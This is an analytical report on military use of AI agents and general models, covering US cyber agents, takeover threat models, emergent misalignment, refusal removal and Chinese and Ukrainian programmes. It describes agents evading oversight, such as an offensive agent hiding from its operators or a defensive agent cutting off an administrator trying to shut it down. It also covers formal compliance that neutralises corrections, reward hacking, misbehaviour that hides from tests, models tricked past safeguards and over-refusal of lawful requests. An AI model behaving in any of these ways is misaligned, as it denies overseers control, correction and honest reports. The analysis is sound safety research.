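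In August Eubank said that the command had not let any agent "assume risk" by itself, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Exercises are part of the pressure to change that. In April the Army had executives from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies work through an imagined crisis in the Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) explains that the participants studied how agents could help fend off continuous attacks. After an Army exercise, Eubank listed 19 changes that were needed, none of them a product, and Breaking Defense reported that the biggest lesson was the need to decide how much risk to accept from agents.

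The Army is also buying a set of defensive agents through Project Griffin, for which more than 100 companies applied. According to DefenseScoop, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told a conference that the agents would respond to intrusions alongside a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army's own Cyber Institute are more cautious. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, they argue that the technology is developing faster than the means to deploy it responsibly, and call the result a "control deficit".

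US Cyber Command's budget request for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme rose from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, which is still only about 0.25% of the $54 billion that the Pentagon wants for its drone warfare group. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is testing commercial models and building systems that let operators switch between them. Nobody seems to have a complete view of the work. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," one official told Matishak. A general policy on guardrails is difficult to enforce when the people in charge don't know what all the projects are.

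The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, has reportedly chosen the most capable model it could get. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) cites two people familiar with the arrangement, who said it would help to infiltrate networks in countries such as China or Iran. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the agency's use of Mythos in live attacks as unconfirmed. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the reported arrangement suggests that officials valued the model's hacking ability enough to work around their dispute with its maker.

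Smaller contractors work between the AI laboratories and military hackers. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reported that a start-up called Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million in 2025 to help American military hackers automate break-ins. Its chief executive told Axios, in *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026), that the founders wanted to "industrialize cyber warfare". Twenty has raised $138 million in total, which SiliconANGLE (2026) considers far too little to train a frontier model, so any general model in its software is probably someone else's.

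### What agents have already done

The first detailed evidence came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations worldwide. It judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Just Security, the hackers tricked the model past its safeguards and built software around it that automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. With people doing only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations if its time was the limit. Anthropic also reported that only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and that the model sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

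This mix of speed and unreliability matched expert opinion at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early that year, concluded that AI could help at many stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one alone. According to TechInformed, that judgment reflected agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from simple errors.

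In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into other companies' networks during testing, using numerous previously unknown flaws and with no operator guiding them there. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* discusses this alongside attacks that people launched deliberately. In one month-long operation, attackers used Claude to help steal large amounts of data from several Mexican government agencies. In August, Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack that it suspected China-linked groups had carried out. The Israeli company Dream concluded that AI agents had taken part in the attack from the first survey of government systems to the theft of data, and had then moved on to the government's technology suppliers.

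DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested a narrower skill in its AI Cyber Challenge, which asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The contest shows that finding flaws, which once needed rare experts, has become cheap, but an intruder must also choose a target, move through a network and avoid notice.

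The best models can do more than most of the known criminal and espionage cases show, because the attackers did not have those models. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in cyber operations and six other areas. All but one of the cases involved the company's less capable models, not those from its two strongest lines. An intelligence agency with authorised access to a stronger model, and with its developer's engineers on site, would start with a large advantage over those attackers.

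### How far a cyber agent is from takeover

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines future agents that could run operations at the level of sophisticated criminal groups and perhaps intelligence agencies. It takes seriously the unlikely but very grave possibilities that an agent's operations accidentally set off a nuclear crisis or that people lose control of rogue agents for a sustained period. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) goes further and argues that fully autonomous military agents create a credible path to catastrophe that researchers have neglected.

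Such a catastrophe need not be a takeover. An agent that shut down power stations across a continent could kill a great many people without gaining anything lasting. The table compares what a cyber unit would want from an offensive agent with what a takeover would require.

| Feature | What a cyber unit wants | What takeover would require |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An enemy network that the operator chose | Many networks, including its own side's |
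| Concealment | From the enemy's defenders | From its own operators as well |
| Independence | Until the mission ends | With no end point |
| Copies | On devices in the target network, deleted afterwards | Lasting copies of the whole model on powerful computers |
| Resources | The operator supplies them | Its own supply of computing power and money |
| Objective | A stated effect on a target | Lasting power over people and institutions |

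The largest difference is in the objective. An agent whose only goal is to disable a server has no use for power once the server is down. To become a takeover risk, it would need a goal that extends beyond the mission. ECHOTRIBBLE's published requirements don't call for one, so it would have to arise by accident in the underlying model's training.

Limited computing power is the next obstacle. If a frontier model had a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each took up half a byte, the model would fill 500 gigabytes. A well-equipped iPad has 16 gigabytes of memory. The copies in the Army's example would therefore have to be either small programs or extensions of a large model running elsewhere, and the extensions would need regular contact with that model, which stealth rules out. An agent of this sort would have to be less general or less independent. That makes ECHOTRIBBLE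 less alarming as a route to takeover than its description suggests, though small models keep improving and some target networks contain very powerful servers. IAPS, the institute that published Kraprayoon's report, has a separate analysis of how rogue agents might obtain the computers and money to keep running.

Military cyber agents come closest to the systems behind takeover risk in their ability to conceal themselves. An agent that can hide its activity from a skilled defender has most of the skills it would need to hide it from its operator, and the design of an offensive mission makes the operator easy to mislead. For example, an agent might leave forty copies of itself on a network, each of which should delete itself at the end of the mission. If a bug keeps one copy from doing so, the operators will hear nothing from it or from the 39 that deleted themselves, so they cannot use silence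 to confirm that every copy is gone.

Just Security recommends that any private company using AI agents in cyber operations on the government's behalf monitor them in real time, be able to intervene or shut them down, and keep tamper-proof logs. These safeguards suit an agent in a data centre. But an operator can't monitor or shut down an agent in real time if it rarely makes contact, and an agent that deletes itself destroys its log unless it sends the log home first. People would therefore be less likely to catch a misaligned offensive agent in time than a misaligned planning agent in a headquarters.

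### Why operators would still limit their agents

Military hackers have strong operational reasons not to release an agent they cannot control. Getting into a well-defended network can take months, and one clumsy action can alert the defenders and waste the whole effort. An agent that went beyond its task could disrupt another American unit's operation in the same network or reveal how an intelligence agency was monitoring it. Governments often want to be able to deny an attack, which becomes harder with every stray copy the enemy can study. Hostile states can also reuse captured code.

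Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows both the strength and the limits of these reasons. Researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its designers made it attack only equipment that matched a particular installation and stop spreading after a date in June 2012. It still got out of the Iranian plant and reached many thousands of computers around the world. The limits on its effects held, and almost all of those computers were undamaged, but the designers failed to keep it secret, and security researchers discovered it in 2010.

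Those limits were possible because Stuxnet was a narrow system. Its designers could specify exactly which equipment to attack and test that condition on a copy. When an agent chooses more of its own methods, such a condition covers less of what it does. Operators could still let an agent explore freely but require a matching target, or a person's approval, before it damaged anything. That would be a good compromise for many missions, but it would leave the exploration unsupervised, and in the OpenAI incident the unauthorised break-ins were themselves the harm.

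Legal approval is a further restraint. American officials authorise offensive operations for particular targets and purposes, and much of the procedure is secret. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 gives some idea of the terms. It sets up a programme in which private companies, under federal control, conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, and it forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to an armed attack. Just Security points out that it does not prohibit the use of AI agents.

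Approval of this kind covers an intended target and effect. It can't cover every machine the operation passes through, so human hackers who end up inside a water utility are expected to stop and ask. An agent with minimal contact would have to recognise that it should ask, and then either contact its operators or guess. The authorisation process makes reckless use less likely, but it depends on the agent having the judgment that Marcellino thinks current systems lack.

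These restraints should keep most offensive agents on short missions with limited effects, and most of them come from military self-interest and would apply even without civilian law. The restraints protect much less well against defensive agents, because a military has no need to deny defending its own network and no secret access to lose. Defensive agents also stay in place permanently, on powerful computers that the military owns and maintains, beside the systems that hold its orders and personnel records.

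To be useful against a fast intruder, a defensive agent needs permission to disconnect machines and cancel logins. People would use the same controls to stop an agent. If the Army lets such agents respond on their own, as Pugh suggested it might, a misaligned one could disconnect the administrator who was trying to shut it down, and this would appear in the log as an ordinary response to suspicious activity.

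## What military adaptation does to a general model

Once an armed force has a general model, the military or its contractors can modify it. The changes could introduce misalignment or hide it from testers, so adaptation affects the answers to the third and fourth of the five questions.

Much military use involves no adaptation. Fortune (2026) reported that the version of ChatGPT on the GenAI.mil portal does not use military data to train its models. Most of the work it supports is unclassified paperwork. Other models have been adapted. Anthropic writes in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that they passed the same safety testing as its other models. According to the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic acknowledged that its constitution, the statement of values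 it uses to train Claude, does not govern military deployments.

Four changes come up in discussions of military models, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Change | What is public | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses less | Anthropic's statement, and refusal tests on one company's military models | How far other laboratories have gone on classified networks |
| The model learns from classified data | A Pentagon plan | That this training has begun |
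| The model trains on deceiving or harming an enemy | Requirements for hacking agents that hide | That anyone trains a general model on such tasks |
| Fewer outsiders test the model | Cuts to Pentagon testing, and private test sets | That dangerous behaviour goes unnoticed as a result |

### Refusal, obedience and aims

A refusal is a model declining a user's request because its training marked the request as unsafe or against policy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that a refusal disobeys the user but not the developer, who built it in. A model that won't explain to a soldier how a roadside bomb works is behaving as its developer intended.

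Obedience to the chain of command means following the people who have authority over the system, including when they correct it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. An army wants the corrigible kind, because a submissive planning agent could act against its commander by carrying out an instruction hidden in an intercepted enemy message.

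Misalignment concerns the aims behind an agent's behaviour, so a misaligned agent may never refuse an order. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) describes military agents that formally accept a correction while neutralising it. For example, if a general ordered an agent to stop sending fuel through a certain depot, the agent could comply, set up a second depot a kilometre away and carry on with the same plan, while every log entry recorded an obeyed order.

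Refusal training can make misbehaviour harder to find. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave agents two versions of the same task, one that demanded a result and one that only offered an incentive to reach it. Agents that misbehaved in only one version did so more often when the prompt demanded the result. But some broke the rules only under the incentive, partly because the blunt wording of the demand triggered their refusal training and the vaguer wording of the incentive did not.

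### How often general models refuse soldiers

A model may still refuse a request that "any lawful use" contract terms permit. The most detailed measurements of refusals come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that troops might commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The company tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions.

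| Model | Answered | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |

In most of the remaining cases the model changed the subject, gave a vague reply or returned a blank. Newer models have since replaced all five. The veterans also picked questions likely to trigger refusals, so the rates are a poor measure of how the models handle ordinary work. The company also sells an alternative.

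In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found far fewer refusals with a different kind of prompt. They gave nine models 136 tactical scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and asked for a decision. Refusal rates ranged from 0.7 percent for a small Qwen model to 18.4 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. Refusals seemed to depend more on topic than on legality. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario from the former Soviet region, where the violence was similar.

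Models usually refuse openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model's refusal rate is "completely decoupled" from its compliance with the law of war when it does answer. In their best example, Claude Opus 4.6 refused less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and complied more (92 percent against 85). Across all nine models, though, those that refused more generally complied more, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. The three small models hardly ever refused and complied less than 40 percent of the time. Larger models probably both refuse more and comply more, so the comparison can't show how removing refusals from a given model would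 affect its compliance.

### Models adapted for soldiers

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company EdgeRunner fine-tuned a small open model from OpenAI, meaning it trained the finished model further on specialised examples. Language models turned military documents into 1.6 million questions and answers, and another model discarded the poor ones. The fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the company's military tests and did almost as well as the original model on general ones.

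The adapted model kept refusing the veterans' questions and answered 3.0 percent of them, the same share as the original. Its added military knowledge did not make it more willing to discuss military subjects.

The company then altered the model's weights to suppress refusals, a technique known as abliteration. A moderate version raised the answer rate to 69.5 percent but lowered the model's scores on military and general tests by about 2 percent, and its score on a test of popular misconceptions by 13 percent. A stronger version answered 93 percent of the questions, but its military performance fell by 14 percent. The company considers such losses unacceptable and wants developers to build military models without the safety examples that block missions, while keeping other safety behaviour.

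Other work also finds a loss of truthfulness. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that adapting a model for criminal courts lowered its score on the misconceptions test by 7.1 points and barely changed its other abilities. But the adapted model's summaries kept crucial details of an offence that the original had sometimes left out. An intelligence analyst would have the same reason to want this kind of adaptation.

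In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested whether removing a model's refusals has side effects on a task unrelated to safety. Two models and their altered versions made 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The originals never refused the task, yet the altered versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words of doubt in their explanations. A planning agent with the same tilt would recommend more attacks on the same evidence, though nobody has shown that the effect carries over from shares to military plans.

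### The emergent misalignment experiments

Editing out refusals changes a model slightly in many places. In 2025, researchers found that narrow training sometimes changed a model's behaviour much more.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. When asked about other things, the model sometimes praised Nazis, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight open-ended questions, and the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

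The controls matter most for the military case. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control contained the same dangerous code, but the assistant was no longer betraying the user.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers extended the result by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong advice in any of these fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice.

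The researchers also tested "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Fine-tuning on bad advice affected these about as much as the ordinary models. But when the researchers instead rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. That is the nearest published result to a military model that was never trained to refuse and is then trained with rewards on another task. Even before fine-tuning on bad advice, the helpful-only GPT-4o suggested suicide to vulnerable users, a fault its developers hadn't known about.

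Wang and colleagues traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model, mainly one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it in a misaligned model largely restored normal behavior. On this account, a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains. Training it to give bad advice strengthens a villain character, since that is what a villain would do, and so strengthens the villain's other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, linked similar patterns in four open models to stories about villains and domination. Cleaning up the original text may not help much, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models given better-behaved text in early training were just as vulnerable.

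The size of the effect varies widely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how much each model worsened as a share of the most it could have worsened. Model averages ranged from 0.1 to 56.5 percent, and the two newest models changed least. One of those two may have changed little only because the training method affected just part of it. The model that worsened most had also become less capable, which could explain some of its score.

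Their figures also show that misalignment can increase without a fall in refusals. Average refusal rates changed by less than seven percentage points in every model and rose slightly in three. Gemma-4-31B refused marginally more after training, but its deception rose 42.5 percent of the way from its starting level to the maximum. Counting only refusals would have made that model seem slightly safer.

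### Remedies that hide the problem

In an early attempt at repair, Wang and colleagues cut misaligned answers to 0.1 percent with only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) later found that much of this kind of quick recovery came from differences in the length of the training answers, and that the misalignment was more brittle than earlier work had suggested.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious problem: the usual tests can miss misbehavior. They trained models on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In the usual tests, GPT-4o misbehaved in less than 0.4 percent of answers, even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the reply as Python, which resembled the training data, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code misbehaved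 in 22.3 percent of answers. Some models still reacted to such cues after training on a further 10,000 ordinary examples.

Another remedy is an inoculation prompt, an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable for that exercise. It works well on standard tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that similar instructions, and even instructions with the opposite meaning, could later trigger the misbehaviour. They still think these remedies are worth using because the remedies lower the overall rate of misbehaviour.

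### Whether military data resembles the harmful data

The EdgeRunner records look much more like the correct-advice controls than like the insecure code. An accurate answer from an Army manual about treating a chest wound is grim but honest. In the experiments, bad advice about car repairs was enough to cause misalignment, and violent subject matter was not the cause.

Offensive work is harder to classify. An agent that learns to write a false radio message or a program that hides on an enemy's server is learning to deceive, but its target is someone its operator wants deceived. That resembles the educational control, which seemed harmless until Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on those examples misbehaved when a prompt mentioned educational purposes. If the parallel holds, a model trained for offensive operations could behave well in an office and badly in settings that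 resembled its training, which is where the military would use it.

The essay *Emergent misalignment and the Anthropic dispute* argues that training frontier systems for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons could cause emergent misalignment. This is an extrapolation, since no public experiment seems to have trained a general model on military deception and then tested it for misalignment in other areas.

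Training by rewards in a simulator may carry more risk than either kind of text. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in its March 2026 report about systems trained for tactical success without regard for escalation. If a simulator scores a planning agent by the targets it destroys and counts decoys as full kills, the agent could learn to cheat by attacking decoys. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose in its tests once models learned to cheat on their rewards, but not in models that never learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues saw a narrower effect in models that cheated on coding problems. Those models passed the main misalignment test but deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often. Commercial laboratories face the same problem, so the military would add to it mainly by using poorer simulators or checking them less.

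### Is a model that never refuses easier to control?

Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, objects to a company's policy preferences being "baked into the model". Such preferences could affect control of weapons as well as fighting power. For example, a model could refuse to tell an officer how to disable a runaway armed drone because the question sounds violent.

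Some people who worry about takeover reach a similar conclusion. According to a comment on *Claude's new constitution*, they think a model trained simply to obey is safer than one trained to hold long-term values, because such values could lead it to subvert human oversight for the greater good. This fits Carlsmith's condition that seizing power makes sense to an agent only if it cares about distant outcomes. The commenter doubts that the difference would last, since an obedient model would still receive long-term goals in its instructions. An order to win a military campaign would be such a goal.

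The first argument against a model that refuses nobody is that it will also obey an intruder who steals a login. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines military alignment as staying within lawful orders, mission objectives and ethical limits. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) adds that guardrails could raise an alarm when someone does something the military would want to prevent or prosecute.

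Models altered to remove refusals also became less accurate about popular misconceptions and expressed less doubt, which weakens the human check on an agent's advice. However, none of these studies showed an altered model seeking power.

Michael's argument is strong when a model refuses lawful questions because of their topic. It does not justify removing refusals of unlawful orders or of requests from people without authority, which a developer could keep. On the published evidence, removing refusals makes a model somewhat less truthful, but is less likely to give it bad aims than rewarding it for the wrong things.

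### Fewer people in a position to notice

Detecting such a change depends on who may test the adapted model. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. EdgeRunner keeps most of its military test sets private for security reasons, though service members and civil servants may ask to audit them. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), Anthropic had not checked that Claude could reliably compile target lists, and only learned afterwards that the military had used it to plan the January raid into Venezuela.

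Training on classified data would narrow the group further. Under the Pentagon's plan, as The Decoder describes it, a copy of the model would train in an accredited data centre, the Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need a clearance to see it. Dubiński and colleagues showed that testers may have to imitate the training data to reveal hidden misbehaviour. An outside evaluator without a clearance could run every public misalignment test on such a model, find no problems, and still miss the kind of prompt that triggers misbehaviour.

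## China, Russia and states at war

Most of the evidence so far is American, because the United States publishes its weapons rules and journalists can sue to obtain its contracts. According to that evidence, the Pentagon buys mostly narrow weapons, gets its general models from commercial laboratories, and has its strongest reasons for using agents in headquarters and cyber units. Other armed forces work under different laws, and some have spent years in a large war. If they have made similar choices, the technology probably explains the pattern more than American rules do.

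### China's "intelligentized" army

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In 2020 Xi summed up the army's modernisation in three steps. The army first gets modern weapons, then connects them and collects their data, and finally uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions, a step called "intelligentization". Xi wants a world-class military by the middle of the century. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, describes a Politburo study session in July 2026 where Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous control.

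Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles for RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, mostly from journals in which Chinese military researchers publish. Most of the articles are about the kill chain. For example, two officers from an air-defence brigade propose an "order dispatch" model, in which nobody assigns a weapon to a target in advance. Software issues a live list of targets, works out the damage each available weapon could do, assigns the strikes and finishes by "autonomously closing the kill chain".

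Automating the matching of targets to weapons would remove people from very important decisions, but it would not need a general model, because this is a scheduling problem that ordinary software can solve. The term "multiagent collaboration" in Chinese papers can also mislead, because the agents are mostly drones that follow rules for flying in formation and dividing up tasks.

Wang and colleagues at RAND found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. They found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate many machines in combat. However, Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarms on real aircraft, with one operator controlling more than 200 drones.

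### DeepSeek on military networks

General models are entering the PLA as well. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of military procurement notices over six months that specified tools based on DeepSeek. Taiwan News, citing Reuters, gives a lower count of about a dozen tenders in 2025. Either figure is tiny beside the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement site posts every day.

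Some of the requests concern cyber operations. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber range, a practice network for hackers. The range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This is much less than the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, because a practice network contains no real enemy, but it suggests a similar aim.

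In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report on Chinese models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the report found that the PLA had explored running DeepSeek and three other Chinese model families on isolated internal networks, for software development and AI agents. The military also sought servers that could run such models for a command system, according to procurement records. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The committees' chairmen want to bar Chinese models from American federal contracts, so they had reason to stress these links, though the procurement records come from the PLA itself.

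*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the largest collection of the PLA's AI-related requests, more than 9,000 published in 2023 and 2024. One was for "large foundation models" to work alongside specialised ones on video, speech, text and code, and another was for control of more than 80 aircraft at distances of over 200 miles. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapon.

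Chinese companies supply much of their military's AI, as American companies do for the Pentagon. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 764 AI-related military contracts won by firms that report no state ownership, more than either of the other two supplier groups won. One of the biggest contractors supplying DeepSeek to the military is a private company in Shanxi that builds servers around Huawei's chips.

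A military can run an open-weight model without the developer's consent. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but DeepSeek could not refuse a PLA unit that had copied its weights onto an isolated network. The developer would also have no logs of that use for a civilian regulator to request.

The PLA also draws on American AI models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which show military researchers using the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese ones. This is an inexpensive way to improve a model, but it requires a better one that someone else has already trained. None of these records describes the PLA training a frontier model of its own.

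The records are limited because a request for bids shows only what an office wanted, and a patent only what an inventor thought of. In an earlier review of such documents, carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built. The records also omit classified purchases, which would probably include the most capable agents. Wang and colleagues sometimes had only a paper's abstract, and could not tell which papers had influenced any real programme.

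### The Party, the commander and the machine

The PLA serves the Communist Party first and the state second, and political officers work alongside its commanders to keep it loyal. An AI agent that pursued its own aims would threaten the control that the Party has spent decades building. China might therefore be more cautious than the United States about giving machines authority.

*PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, publishes cautious statements about AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles from 2018 to mid-2026. In 2025, 153 articles stated that a human commander keeps the final decision over AI, up from 45 in 2018. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the statements about human control grew somewhat faster than coverage of AI overall. The writers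 mostly gave operational reasons, chiefly that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and they invoked Party control less than a twentieth as often.

Lim cautions that the newspaper prints only what the leadership authorises, so the counts reflect an official position, not what officers believe. The counts come from keyword searches, so they measure how often phrases appear.

Officers have practical doubts too. Cheung and Lau report that researchers found DeepSeek's largest model too big for small drones, and that a more compact one sometimes gives unstable advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (2026) reports that *PLA Daily* called it a "severe threat" when models alter facts to suit their users' biases. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau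 of Asian Research, describes an AI "command brain" as a distant goal, held back by political risk, unreliable models and a lack of trustworthy data.

But the leadership also distrusts its officers, which makes machines more attractive. The PLA has a phrase, the "five incapables", for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for these weaknesses. Since then Xi has purged most of the high command. After two more removals in January 2026, only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, one by Xi and the other by a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

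Lim thinks Xi may be betting that AI can replace some of the experience lost in the purges, but gives a good reason to expect this to fail. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have an incentive to exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software then uses those exaggerations as data. *PLA Daily* discusses flawed training data at length and also discusses false reporting, but Lim found no article that connected the purges to the data that military AI needs. Systems that rely on sensors, such as missile guidance and submarine tracking, are mostly unaffected.

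Chinese politics probably harms headquarters software, where a general agent would work, more than it harms narrow weapons. A planner misled by false reports is making an error, which is different from misalignment. But fear of reporting bad news could also weaken supervision. An officer who is afraid to report a failed exercise may also not report that an agent is behaving oddly, especially if the leadership trusts the agent more than the officer.

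Chinese writers more often ignore loss of control than disagree about it, though studies differ on how often they ignore it. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 *PLA Daily* articles on military theory from 2023. Some warned that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions and that crises could move faster than political leaders. Wang and colleagues, who read mostly technical journals from 2024 and 2025, found little about escalation or "uncontrolled AI agency". They suggest that the PLA may lack interest in these topics, discuss them only in internal journals, or leave them to civilian experts.

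They also found no articles on how to make military AI "politically reliable", and wondered whether the PLA assumes it already is. That assumption would be risky, because in the experiments on emergent misalignment, narrow training changed models' behaviour in ways their trainers had not expected.

### What the war in Ukraine has produced

Russia and Ukraine have been under far more pressure to adopt AI than the United States or China. CSIS estimates that drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 long-range attack drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities.

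Most of these drones need an operator and a radio link, which jamming can cut, so both sides have a strong reason to put software on board. In Ukraine, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are now routine. Kempkey and colleagues describe Ukrainian units in which one operator marks a target and a group of drones then coordinates its own strike, the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat.

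CSIS considers Russia's V2U drone the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, in which a drone receives a goal, plans its route, finds a target and chooses how to strike it. Early in its analysis, CSIS says that nobody has fielded such a system, but near the end it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Kempkey and colleagues found no confirmed operational use of swarms that choose and attack targets without human input. The V2U may well be in limited use while its engineers are still improving it.

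Even a perfected V2U would plan only its own flight and, like other attack drones, would lack strategic awareness. So although the war has produced a lot of autonomy in weapons, it has produced very little agency.

The more general software runs on the ground. Ukraine fields about 400 types of drone and keeps track of them with a system called Delta. Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. Developers then added functions as units asked for them, including live video with AI analysis, secure messaging, and tools that keep drones out of each other's way and tell friend from foe. Delta now combines drone and satellite images, data from acoustic sensors, and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Russia has shelved a twenty-year-old project for a grand command network and is building an equivalent of Delta called Svod.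 Its drone units use a civilian-built system called Glaz/Groza.

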